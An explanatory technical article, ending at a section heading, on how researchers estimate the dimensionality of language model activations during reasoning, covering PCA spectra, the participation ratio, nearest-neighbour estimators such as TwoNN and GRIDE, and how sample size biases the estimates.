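# How many dimensions language model activations occupy during reasoning

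## What it means to count the dimensions of a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer changes the numbers but keeps the list the same length. That length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

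A list of 4,000 numbers can vary in far fewer than 4,000 independent ways. For example, a weather station that logs the temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin stores three numbers per reading, but any one of them determines the other two. Researchers have estimated how many dimensions a language model's activation vectors occupy while it works through a problem, and their estimates range from fewer than ten to more than two hundred. Part of that spread may reflect real differences between models, but the researchers also did not all measure the same vectors or use the same definition of "dimension".

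### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same internal plan. Work on a prompt starts with a lookup that gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vector then passes up through the layers, and in each layer two components act on it. The attention block gathers information from the current token position and the earlier ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that the update in layer $\ell$, in the form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, is

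$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out the steps that rescale the vector before each block.) Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting embedding plus everything the blocks below have added. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. An MLP output is the increment that one MLP contributes, before it is added to the residual stream. Hidden states and MLP outputs can vary in quite different ways, so Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) measured both in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*.

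After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model that writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, may repeat this loop hundreds or thousands of times. A response of 300 tokens from a model with 28 layers produces a grid of 8,400 hidden states, with one row per token and one column per layer.

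To count the dimensions that activations occupy, we count the directions in which they vary, whether or not those directions line up with the coordinates. Every vector in the grid has the same number of coordinates, called the ambient dimension, regardless of how the activations vary. Counting only the coordinates that change would not help much, because the result depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without altering the model's behaviour. After the rotation, a movement that used to change one coordinate might change all of them.

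### Which vectors go into the cloud

Researchers estimate dimension from a set of vectors, called a point cloud, because a single vector has no dimension to estimate. Each hidden state is one point in a space with as many axes as the vector has coordinates. Researchers usually fix a layer, but they differ in which points they take from it.

Joshi and colleagues collect one point for each question in a dataset, taken at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model has to produce its answer. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, collect a point for every token the model generates in a response. They treat the points from each response, in order, as a trajectory, estimate a dimension for each trajectory separately, and then combine the results. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language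 Models* (2026) pools generated tokens across 50 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. It uses at most 30 tokens per question, which gives up to 1,500 points for each layer.

A toy model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose we give 100 questions to a model whose hidden states have just three coordinates: the topic of the question, the size of the numbers in it, and how far the solution has progressed.

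- At the last prompt token no solution has begun, so the third coordinate is zero for every question. The points spread over a flat sheet, and the cloud has two dimensions.
- Along one response, topic and number size stay put while progress climbs. The trajectory has one dimension.
- In the pool of all tokens from all 100 responses, everything varies, and the count is three.

All three numbers are correct for the same model, questions and layer. The dimension of the last-prompt-token cloud measures how many ways the model's encodings of the questions differ just before it answers. The dimension of the trajectory measures how many directions the activations move through while the model works on one problem. The pooled cloud mixes both kinds of variation, and its dimension alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

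One also cannot infer the pooled count from the trajectories. If the toy model had more coordinates and each of the 100 responses ran along a straight line in a new direction, every trajectory would still have one dimension, but the pool would span at least a hundred. Nor does a low count at the last prompt token provide information about a chain of thought, because that cloud contains no reasoning tokens. In the multiple-choice tests of Joshi and colleagues, the next token is the letter of the answer, so the model writes no reasoning.

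Some researchers also average activations before measuring their dimension. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023), which mainly studies transformers for proteins and images, averages the vectors of all tokens in a sequence to get one point per sequence. In a test on a set of small images, averaging lowered the estimated dimension, but the estimate still rose and fell across layers in the same pattern.

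### The bent wire

Even for a fixed cloud of activations, the number of dimensions can mean either how many numbers are needed to locate a point within the cloud or how many independent directions the cloud spans. For a straight wire, both counts are one, since the distance from one end locates any point and the wire runs in a single direction. If the wire is bent into a flat ring, it spans two directions, and if it is pulled into a coil, it spans three, though one number still locates any point on it. Three is the limit in ordinary space, but in a space with thousands of axes the wire can span hundreds of directions and still need only one number to locate a point.

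The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the cloud lies. A linear count is the number of straight directions the cloud takes up. It is usually made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the cloud varies most and ranks them by variance. Real clouds vary a little in nearly every direction, so a linear count needs a rule for discounting the small ones, such as counting the fewest directions that together hold 95% of the variance. Counts of this kind are called effective dimension.

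Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) complain that studies use different notions of dimensionality and lack a common terminology. One of their examples is a population of cells in the mouse thalamus that tracks which way the animal's head is facing. The cells' joint activity forms a ring, and a single angle specifies a position on it. But the ring is twisted like an elastic band, so its linear dimension is much larger than one.

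Hidden states in language models can also lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They took hidden states from the second layer, averaged them separately for each count from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The averages lie along a curve. The character count alone fixes a point's position on it, but it takes six principal components to capture 95% of the variance.

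The curve matters to the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading directions from the hidden states, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they substituted the average for a different character count within the six directions, the model changed its decision about breaking the line. They argue that the curve bends because a single straight axis cannot keep 150 values far enough apart to distinguish them, while a separate direction for each value would use more dimensions than necessary. A linear fit also recovers the character count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not rule out a curved representation.

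The ratio of six to one does not carry over to reasoning, because tracking line length is very different from solving a maths problem and averaging removes everything else that varies between tokens. But it does show that the two counts differ in a working language model, so one cloud of activations could have an intrinsic dimension below ten and an effective dimension above a hundred. The terminology in the literature makes this difference easy to miss. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) defines an effective dimension from PCA variances but calls it a measure of "intrinsic dimensionality", although it counts straight directions.

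### Why researchers expected a low number

The expectation comes from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that data with many coordinates often lie near a surface with few dimensions. Valeriani and colleagues give the usual reason, that real data are strongly constrained. Most random arrangements of pixels are not photographs, and most random strings of amino acids are not working proteins. Their measurements support the hypothesis. In protein models whose vectors have between 480 and 2,560 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension peaked at roughly 20 to 32 in the early layers and then settled between 5 and 7.

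The design of transformers partly supports this. An attention block has many heads that work in parallel, and each head often operates on only 64 or 128 dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that two language models represent features in low-rank subspaces of the residual stream. These subspaces span only a few directions, and later layers use them as input.

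But Elhage and colleagues also expected the residual stream to be crowded. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and they can pass information to later layers only through the stream. This argument suggests that a model should use all the dimensions available.

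The two expectations may well be compatible, because a model could fill its activation space over the whole range of text it handles but use only a small part of that space for any one problem. The measured dimension would then depend heavily on how varied the chosen vectors are.

The number of dimensions a model's activations occupy does not by itself show how the model is reasoning. Masoomi and colleagues take a low effective dimension as a sign of simple, structured reasoning, and a high one as a sign of reasoning with many facets. Ma and colleagues also regard low dimension as necessary for structured reasoning, but they warn against treating lower as better. Extreme compression would leave a trajectory no freedom to represent intermediate steps, and in their comparison the models with lower intrinsic dimension did not consistently perform better. A model stuck repeating one sentence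 should also produce a low number. A high number could come from a model weighing many considerations at once, from noise, or from a text that covers more subjects. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a trade-off in brains that might also apply to language models: more linear dimensions make it easier to extract separate variables without interference, but too many can hurt generalisation.

### A different quantity with the same name

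Machine learning researchers also use "intrinsic dimension" for a count of parameters, the numbers in a model that training sets, rather than for a property of hidden states. They freeze the original model and let training change it only through $d$ new parameters. The smallest $d$ at which the model reaches a target accuracy on a task is the intrinsic dimension of that learning problem.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied this measure to reasoning. They trained Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, using solutions in 14 styles that ranged from bare answers through short explanations to executable programs. For each style they repeated the training with 20 (1B) or 30 (4B) different numbers of trainable parameters, using LoRA, a method that confines the changes in a weight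 matrix to a product of two small matrices. The intrinsic dimension of a style was the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached a common threshold, 90% of the best training accuracy that any style achieved after one pass through the data. On the 4B model, executed programs needed 1.49 million parameters and reached 46% overall test accuracy, while bare answers needed 5,246 million and reached 7%. Across all 14 styles, a lower intrinsic dimension went with better generalisation, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Solution length was a much weaker predictor (0.31 and 0.24). But on a set of visual and pattern puzzles, where they compared only four styles, bare answers needed the fewest parameters and also scored best.

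This is not evidence that good reasoning occupies few dimensions in activation space. The measure counts parameters, and a count of a million and a half cannot be a number of directions in a vector with a few thousand coordinates. As Masoomi and colleagues point out, the measure also describes a whole training set of solutions and requires dozens of training runs, whereas the dimension of a trajectory comes from one response and requires no training. A style of reasoning might take few parameters to learn and still move the hidden states in many directions. Prasad and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their correlation does not rule this out.

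## How the participation ratio, PCA spectra and nearest-neighbour estimators work

We compute both effective and intrinsic dimension from a table with one row for each hidden state in the cloud and one column for each coordinate. We get the effective dimension by measuring how much the cloud varies along each direction, then counting the directions by some rule. The intrinsic dimension depends only on the distances between points, and we estimate it from how those distances grow as we move from a point's nearest neighbour to its next nearest, and so on. Neither calculation uses the order of the rows, so shuffling a response's hidden states would not change the result.

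### From the table to a PCA spectrum

Call the table $X$, with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. The first step is to centre it by subtracting each column's average from the entries in that column, which removes the position of the cloud and leaves only its spread. Centring can matter a great deal. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, examined the embedding vectors of 994 unused placeholder tokens in the vocabulary of BERT, a small language model from 2018. Their average length fell from 1.16 to 0.125 after Hadfield subtracted the component they had in common.

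The centred table $X_c$ gives the covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\, X_c^\top X_c.$$

Each entry on the diagonal of $C$ is the variance of one coordinate. Each entry off the diagonal measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The diagonal depends on the choice of axes, so PCA looks instead for directions $u_i$ on which $C$ acts as plain multiplication:

$$C u_i = \lambda_i u_i.$$

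The direction $u_i$ is a principal component, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along it. The PCA spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. Rotating the axes changes the entries of $C$ but not its eigenvalues.

Take four points in a plane: $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their average is zero, so they are already centred, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

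The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the cloud has a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one, even though both coordinates have a variance of 5.

Some software divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$, which multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor and doesn't affect the counts below. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation before running PCA generally does affect them, because it changes the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. The covariance matrix of $N$ centred points has at most $N-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the activations from a 300-token response can occupy at most 299 linear directions, however wide the model is.

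### The participation ratio and the variance threshold

The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the PR is $m$, so it is 1 when one eigenvalue holds all the variance. Other spectra give values between 1 and the number of nonzero eigenvalues, usually not whole numbers. For the four points above, the PR is $10^2/(81+1)$, or about 1.22. We can compute the PR without finding the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of $C$.

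It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of shares. If $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance along component $i$, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same concentration of variance as the activations. Economists use the same calculation to convert the market shares of unequal firms into an equivalent number of equal firms.

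The threshold count $d_{0.95}$ is the smallest number of components that together hold 95% of the variance:

$$d_{0.95} = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D} \ge 0.95 \right\}.$$

PCA90 is the same count with a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95. For the four points, the first component holds 90% of the variance, so PCA90 is 1 and $d_{0.95}$ is 2. If we keep only the first $d_{0.95}$ components of each hidden state, the average squared error is at most 5% of the total variance.

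### One spectrum, two very different counts

Suppose a cloud varies strongly in one direction and weakly in many others, with one eigenvalue of 100 and one hundred eigenvalues of 1. The total variance is 200, and

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{200^2}{100^2 + 100 \times 1^2} = \frac{40{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 3.96.$$

Here, 95% of the variance is 190 units. The first component accounts for 100 units and each of the others for one, so we need 90 more components, and $d_{0.95}$ is 91. The participation ratio of the same cloud is about four.

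The gap comes from the squares in the formula for the PR. The large direction holds half the variance, and the hundred small ones together hold the other half. But the large direction has a share of 0.5, which contributes 0.25 to $\sum_i p_i^2$, while each small direction has a share of 0.005 and contributes 0.000025. All hundred together contribute 0.0025, about 1% of the sum. Whenever one direction holds half the variance, the PR cannot exceed 4, however many directions share the other half. A threshold count weights all variance equally, so it takes many components to capture the variance in a tail of many small directions.

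Changing the spectrum shows how differently the two counts react:

| Spectrum | PR | PCA90 | $d_{0.95}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvalue of 100, one hundred of 1 | 3.96 | 81 | 91 |
| One eigenvalue of 100, two hundred of 0.5 | 3.98 | 161 | 181 |
| One hundred eigenvalues of 1 | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Spreading the tail over twice as many directions doubles $d_{0.95}$ but barely changes the PR. Deleting the single large direction multiplies the PR by 25 but adds only four to $d_{0.95}$. So when the PR of a model's hidden states changes from one layer to the next, the cause may be a single direction growing or shrinking. A large change in $d_{0.95}$ usually involves many directions.

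Researchers also apply the PR formula to different quantities. Hadfield's "Patnaik-Pearson dimension" uses the singular values of the centred table instead of the variances. These singular values are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, also use singular values to compute the participation ratio of a regression matrix. For the worked spectrum, the singular values are proportional to one 10 and one hundred 1s, so the formula gives $110^2/200$, or 60.5, compared with about 4 when it uses the variances. The singular-value version is generally higher because taking square roots shrinks the largest value relative to the smaller ones.

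### TwoNN: dimension from two distances

Bending a surface raises a PCA dimension count but hardly affects nearest-neighbour estimators, which use patches small enough to be almost flat. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only each point and its two nearest neighbours, the smallest patch that can work. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.01.

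Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4, the volume of a ball by 8, and the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024. In a high-dimensional cloud, a slightly larger radius therefore takes in many more points, and the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

To turn this into an estimate, assume that near a given point the others lie at random on a $d$-dimensional surface, independently of one another and with constant density $\rho$. This is a Poisson process. A region of volume $V$ then contains $\rho V$ points on average, and it is empty with probability $e^{-\rho V}$. (To see why, cut the region into $n$ tiny cells, each empty with probability $1 - \rho V/n$, and let $n$ grow.)

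Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to the first and second neighbours, and let $\omega_d$ be the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour has volume $v_1$, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume $v_2$:

$$v_1 = \omega_d\, r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d).$$

The volume $v_1$ exceeds some value $v$ only if a ball of volume $v$ around the point is empty, which has probability $e^{-\rho v}$. Starting from the first neighbour and moving outwards, the same argument gives the same probability for $v_2$. The two volumes are independent, because the ball and the shell do not overlap. The chance that the shell is more than $t$ times as large as the ball is therefore

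$$P\!\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1} > t\right) = \int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho v}\, e^{-\rho t v}\, dv = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

We use a ratio because the density $\rho$ then drops out. Otherwise, we would also have to estimate how densely the hidden states fill their surface.

Now write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Dividing the two volumes gives $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, so the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ is $m^{-d}$. The cumulative distribution and the density of $\mu$ are

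$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

This is a Pareto distribution, and $d$ is its only unknown.

Setting $F(\mu) = 1/2$ gives the median ratio, $2^{1/d}$:

- for $d = 2$, the median ratio is 1.41;
- for $d = 10$, it is 1.07;
- for $d = 100$, it is 1.007.

In ten dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically only 7% farther away than the nearest. Going from 50 dimensions to 100 lowers the median ratio of the two distances from 1.014 to 1.007, so high dimension estimates depend on very small differences in distance.

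### Fitting the ratios

Facco and colleagues estimate $d$ by rearranging the cumulative distribution:

$$-\log\bigl(1 - F(\mu)\bigr) = d \log \mu.$$

If we plot the left side against $\log \mu$, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. We compute the ratio for every point, sort the $N$ ratios from smallest to largest, and use $i/N$ to estimate $F$ at the $i$-th ratio. The slope of the best-fitting line through the origin is the estimated dimension.

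The fit cannot include the largest ratio, because its estimated $F$ is 1, which makes $\log(1-F)$ undefined. Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of ratios. For points filling a 14-dimensional cube, this cut changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91. In a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16, because it removed a few isolated points whose second neighbour was far beyond the first and which had flattened the fitted line.

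Maximum likelihood offers another route, which asks which value of $d$ makes the observed ratios most probable. Treating the ratios as independent, the log-likelihood is

$$\log L(d) = N \log d - (d+1) \sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i.$$

Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $N/d - \sum_i \log \mu_i$. Setting this to zero gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}.$$

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) replaces $N$ with $N-1$ in the numerator, which removes a small upward bias.

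Suppose a cloud of five points gives the ratios 1.05, 1.12, 1.22, 1.41 and 1.70. Their logarithms add up to 1.235, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 4.0, or 3.2 with the correction. A line fitted to the four smallest ratios has a slope of 4.7. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. With many points that fit the assumptions, all three versions converge on the same value, and the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about $d/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.3 for 1,000 points in ten dimensions.

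The derivation assumes constant density only out to each point's second neighbour. Valeriani and colleagues found that, for their protein and image transformers, the density was constant, on average, over about the first six neighbours. The independence assumption is less secure, because nearby points share neighbours and therefore distances.

TwoNN users don't choose a number of neighbours, but they still have to choose a scale. In a dense cloud the second neighbour is close, so the ratio reflects fine detail, including noise, while in a sparse cloud it reflects coarser structure. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on random subsets of decreasing size and look for a plateau, where the estimate stays roughly constant. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate plateaued at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. The full set would have given a higher figure,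 which they attributed to noise. Valeriani and colleagues followed the same procedure and reported their main results from a quarter of the data.

### Using more neighbours: MLE, GRIDE and TLE

Noise can make TwoNN overestimate the dimension, because it uses only the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. Denti and colleagues scattered 5,000 points along a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to every coordinate. TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99. The points were so close together that the distances were mostly noise, which spreads equally in all three directions. Estimators that use more distant neighbours are less affected by noise, but they need the density to stay constant and the surface to stay nearly flat over a larger patch.

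Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had already published an estimator of this kind in 2004. Researchers call it the MLE, for maximum-likelihood estimator, although TwoNN also has a maximum-likelihood form. It uses the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Given the distance to the $k$-th, the other $k-1$ lie at random inside a ball of radius $T_k$. A fraction $(r/T_k)^d$ of that ball's volume lies within a distance $r$ of the centre. It follows that $\log(T_k/T_j)$, for an inner neighbour picked at random, has an average of $1/d$. The estimator takes the average over the inner neighbours and inverts it:

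$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

The user has to choose $k$. With $k = 2$, the estimate uses only the ratio from TwoNN. A larger $k$ gives a steadier estimate because each point contributes $k-1$ pieces of information instead of one. If the results from all points are pooled correctly, the random error falls from about $d/\sqrt{N}$ at $k = 2$ to about $d/\sqrt{N(k-1)}$. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, the error would fall from 0.3 at $k = 2$ to 0.07 at $k = 20$. The improvement is smaller in practice because, as Denti and colleagues point out, large neighbourhoods around different points overlap, so their contributions are not independent.

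However large $k$ is, the MLE still includes the nearest neighbours in its sum, and those are the distances that noise affects most. GRIDE, the estimator that Denti and colleagues propose, leaves them out. The user chooses two ranks, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and GRIDE uses the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ for each point. The Poisson argument still applies, and the density of this ratio is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\, n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-(n_1 d+1)}\,\bigl(1-\mu^{-d}\bigr)^{n_2-n_1-1},$$

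where $B$ is the beta function, a constant once the user has fixed the ranks. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$, the formula reduces to the TwoNN density. In general no closed expression exists for the best $d$, so a computer finds it by maximising

$$N\log d \;-\; n_1 d \sum_i \log \mu_i \;+\; (n_2-n_1-1)\sum_i \log\bigl(1-\mu_i^{-d}\bigr).$$

It is convenient to set $n_2$ to twice $n_1$. The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$ for any $n_1$, as for TwoNN, but the ratios cluster more tightly around it. In ten dimensions, the middle half of the ratios runs from 1.03 to 1.15 for TwoNN, but only from 1.06 to 1.08 for the 20th and 40th neighbours. Denti and colleagues simulated 10,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and found that the estimates gathered more closely around 2 as the ranks increased. Raising $n_1$ also shows how the estimate changes with scale, without discarding data as subsampling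 does. Because GRIDE uses two distances per point where the MLE uses $k$, points are less likely to share neighbours.

TLE usually stands for the tight-localities estimator. It is designed for very small neighbourhoods, where the MLE has few distances to use. Besides the distances from $x$ to its $k$ neighbours, it uses the distances among those neighbours, which gives it many more measurements. It first adjusts these distances, because a neighbour near the edge of the patch has other points on only one side. It then averages logarithms and inverts the result, much as the MLE does. The user again chooses $k$. Ma and colleagues, who estimate a dimension for each response trajectory, expand TLE as "Two-Nearest-Neighbor local estimator". An estimator that uses only two distances at each point would be closer to TwoNN, so the abbreviation alone does not show which calculation produced a reported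 value.

### Local estimates and how to average them

The MLE and TLE give a separate dimension for each point, while TwoNN and GRIDE combine the ratios from all points into one dimension for the whole cloud. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the MLE local and TwoNN global. But Hadfield calls TwoNN local because it uses only each point's immediate surroundings, and contrasts it with a count from the full PCA spectrum. Both usages are reasonable, so papers may label the same estimate differently.

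To report a single number for a layer, a user of the MLE has to average the local estimates. Joshi and colleagues give two options, the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean:

$$\hat d_{\text{arith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \hat d_k(x), \qquad \hat d_{\text{harm}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{\hat d_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the true dimension is the same everywhere, the harmonic mean is the better choice. Each point's neighbours give an unbiased estimate of $1/d$, so it makes sense to average these estimates and invert once at the end. If each estimate is inverted first, a few points with unusually small logarithms can produce very large local dimensions, which pull the arithmetic mean upwards. Under the Poisson assumptions, the arithmetic mean is too high on average by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$, which is about 6% for $k = 20$ and a factor of two for $k = 3$. For $k = 2$ its expected value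 is infinite. Pooling the likelihoods of all the points leads to the harmonic mean, which for $k = 2$ is exactly the maximum-likelihood form of TwoNN, $N/\sum_i \log\mu_i$. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani recommended the harmonic mean in a 2005 comment on Levina and Bickel's estimator.

If the dimension varies across the cloud, neither mean of the local estimates has a simple interpretation. Suppose half the points lie along a curve and the other half fill a nine-dimensional region. With perfect local estimates of 1 and 9, the arithmetic mean is 5 and the harmonic mean is 1.8, but no part of the cloud has either dimension. Joshi and colleagues assume a single surface for each layer, and they point to an estimator called Hidalgo as a way to handle several surfaces.

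### Clouds on which the counts disagree

A wire that bends through many directions can now be written down exactly. Let a single number $t$ run from 0 to $2\pi$, and give each point 200 coordinates:

$$x(t) = (\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 100t,\ \sin 100t).$$

If $t$ is spread evenly, all 200 coordinates have variance 1/2 and are uncorrelated. The spectrum is therefore flat, with a PR of 200 and a $d_{0.95}$ of 190. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because $t$ alone determines every point. TwoNN would estimate this correctly from ten thousand random points, because each point's nearest neighbours would lie just ahead of it or behind it on the curve. With only a few hundred points, the neighbours would be too far apart for TwoNN to recover the intrinsic dimension.

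The PR can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. Hadfield generated 1,000 points in a plane for which TwoNN gave 1.94 and the singular-value formula gave 1.51. Since a plane has only two principal components, a value of 1.51 means that the variance is about 13 times as large in one direction as in the other. The standard PR, computed from variances, would be about 1.15. TwoNN still gives about 2 because almost every point has neighbours on all sides. The difference is larger for the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and one hundred eigenvalues of 1. A Gaussian cloud with those variances has 101 independent coordinates, so its intrinsic dimension is 101, but its PR is about 4.

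## How sample size, noise and outlier coordinates distort the estimates

In the examples so far, we knew each cloud's spectrum exactly. A researcher studying a model has only a sample of hidden states, often from the few hundred tokens of one response, and every estimator can be wrong on a sample. To see how wrong, we can work out what estimate each method would give from 300 points in clouds whose true dimension we know.

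| Cloud of 300 points | True dimension | PR | $d_{0.95}$ | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points, 10 directions | 10 | 9.7 | 10 | about 9 |
| Independent points, 100 directions | 100 | 75 | 83 | about 43 |
| Independent points, 3,584 directions | 3,584 | 277 | 273 | about 290 |
| Random walk, 3,584 directions | 3,584 | 2.5 | 12 | about 64 |

In the first three rows, the points come from a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction. In the last row, each point is the previous point plus a random step in 3,584 dimensions, the width of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. The values are theoretical approximations, not simulation results, and the TwoNN values are for its maximum-likelihood form.

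Only the first row gives an estimate close to the true dimension. The last two rows have the same true dimension, but the PR is 277 in one and 2.5 in the other.

### Too few points

Centred activations from $n$ tokens span at most $n-1$ directions, so a threshold count cannot exceed $n-1$. When the activations vary in far more directions than there are tokens, the count comes close to this limit and mostly measures the length of the response. For example, if activations are independent across tokens and have equal variance in 3,584 directions, $d_{0.95}$ is about 138 with 150 tokens and 273 with 300, but would be 3,405 with an unlimited sample.

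The participation ratio has the same problem, and a short calculation gives its size. Take the inner product of every pair of points and arrange the results in an $n \times n$ table. Apart from a constant factor, this table has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, so the PR is the squared sum of its diagonal divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. Suppose each of the $D$ coordinates has variance 1. The inner product of a point with itself is then about $D$. The inner product of two different points averages zero, but its square averages $D$. With $n$ entries of the first kind and about $n^2$ of the second,

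$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{(nD)^2}{nD^2 + n^2D} = \frac{nD}{n+D}.$$

For $D = 3{,}584$, the PR is about 144 for 150 tokens and 277 for 300.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a rule that also covers clouds with unequal variances:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

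The full version of the rule has a third term for the neurons that a brain recording misses. Language models don't need this term, because researchers can read every coordinate. The rule assumes independent points of similar length, and it works best when both $n$ and the true PR are large.

| True PR | 150 points | 300 points | 1,500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 38 | 43 | 48 |
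| 200 | 86 | 120 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 231 | 600 |

The correction for sample size is therefore small when the PR is low, but may be large when it is high. The bias also affects comparisons between responses of different lengths. If the true PR is 1,000, a 300-token response will appear to occupy about 100 more dimensions than a 150-token response, even though the model works the same way in both.

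One could solve this rule for the true PR, so that a measured 60 from 300 points would become 75. This correction is unreliable near the ceiling, where a small change in the measured PR greatly changes the result. With the same 300 points, a measured 270 would become 2,700 and a measured 280 would become 4,200.

Chun and colleagues instead leave out the terms that cause the bias. In the calculation above, the excess in the denominator comes from the diagonal, where each point is paired with itself, so their estimator averages only over pairs of different points. Centring creates further overlaps because the average subtracted from each point includes that point, so the complete formula uses sets of up to four different points. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the estimator stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias when the sample was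 very small.

Another test compared the ordinary participation ratio (PR) with the corrected version on Meta's Llama 3, using the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary PR was far too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards, as the corrected version did, but it lost some of the finer detail. So a small sample can still show how dimensionality changes between layers if every layer uses the same tokens, even when all the absolute values are wrong.

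### Tokens that follow one another

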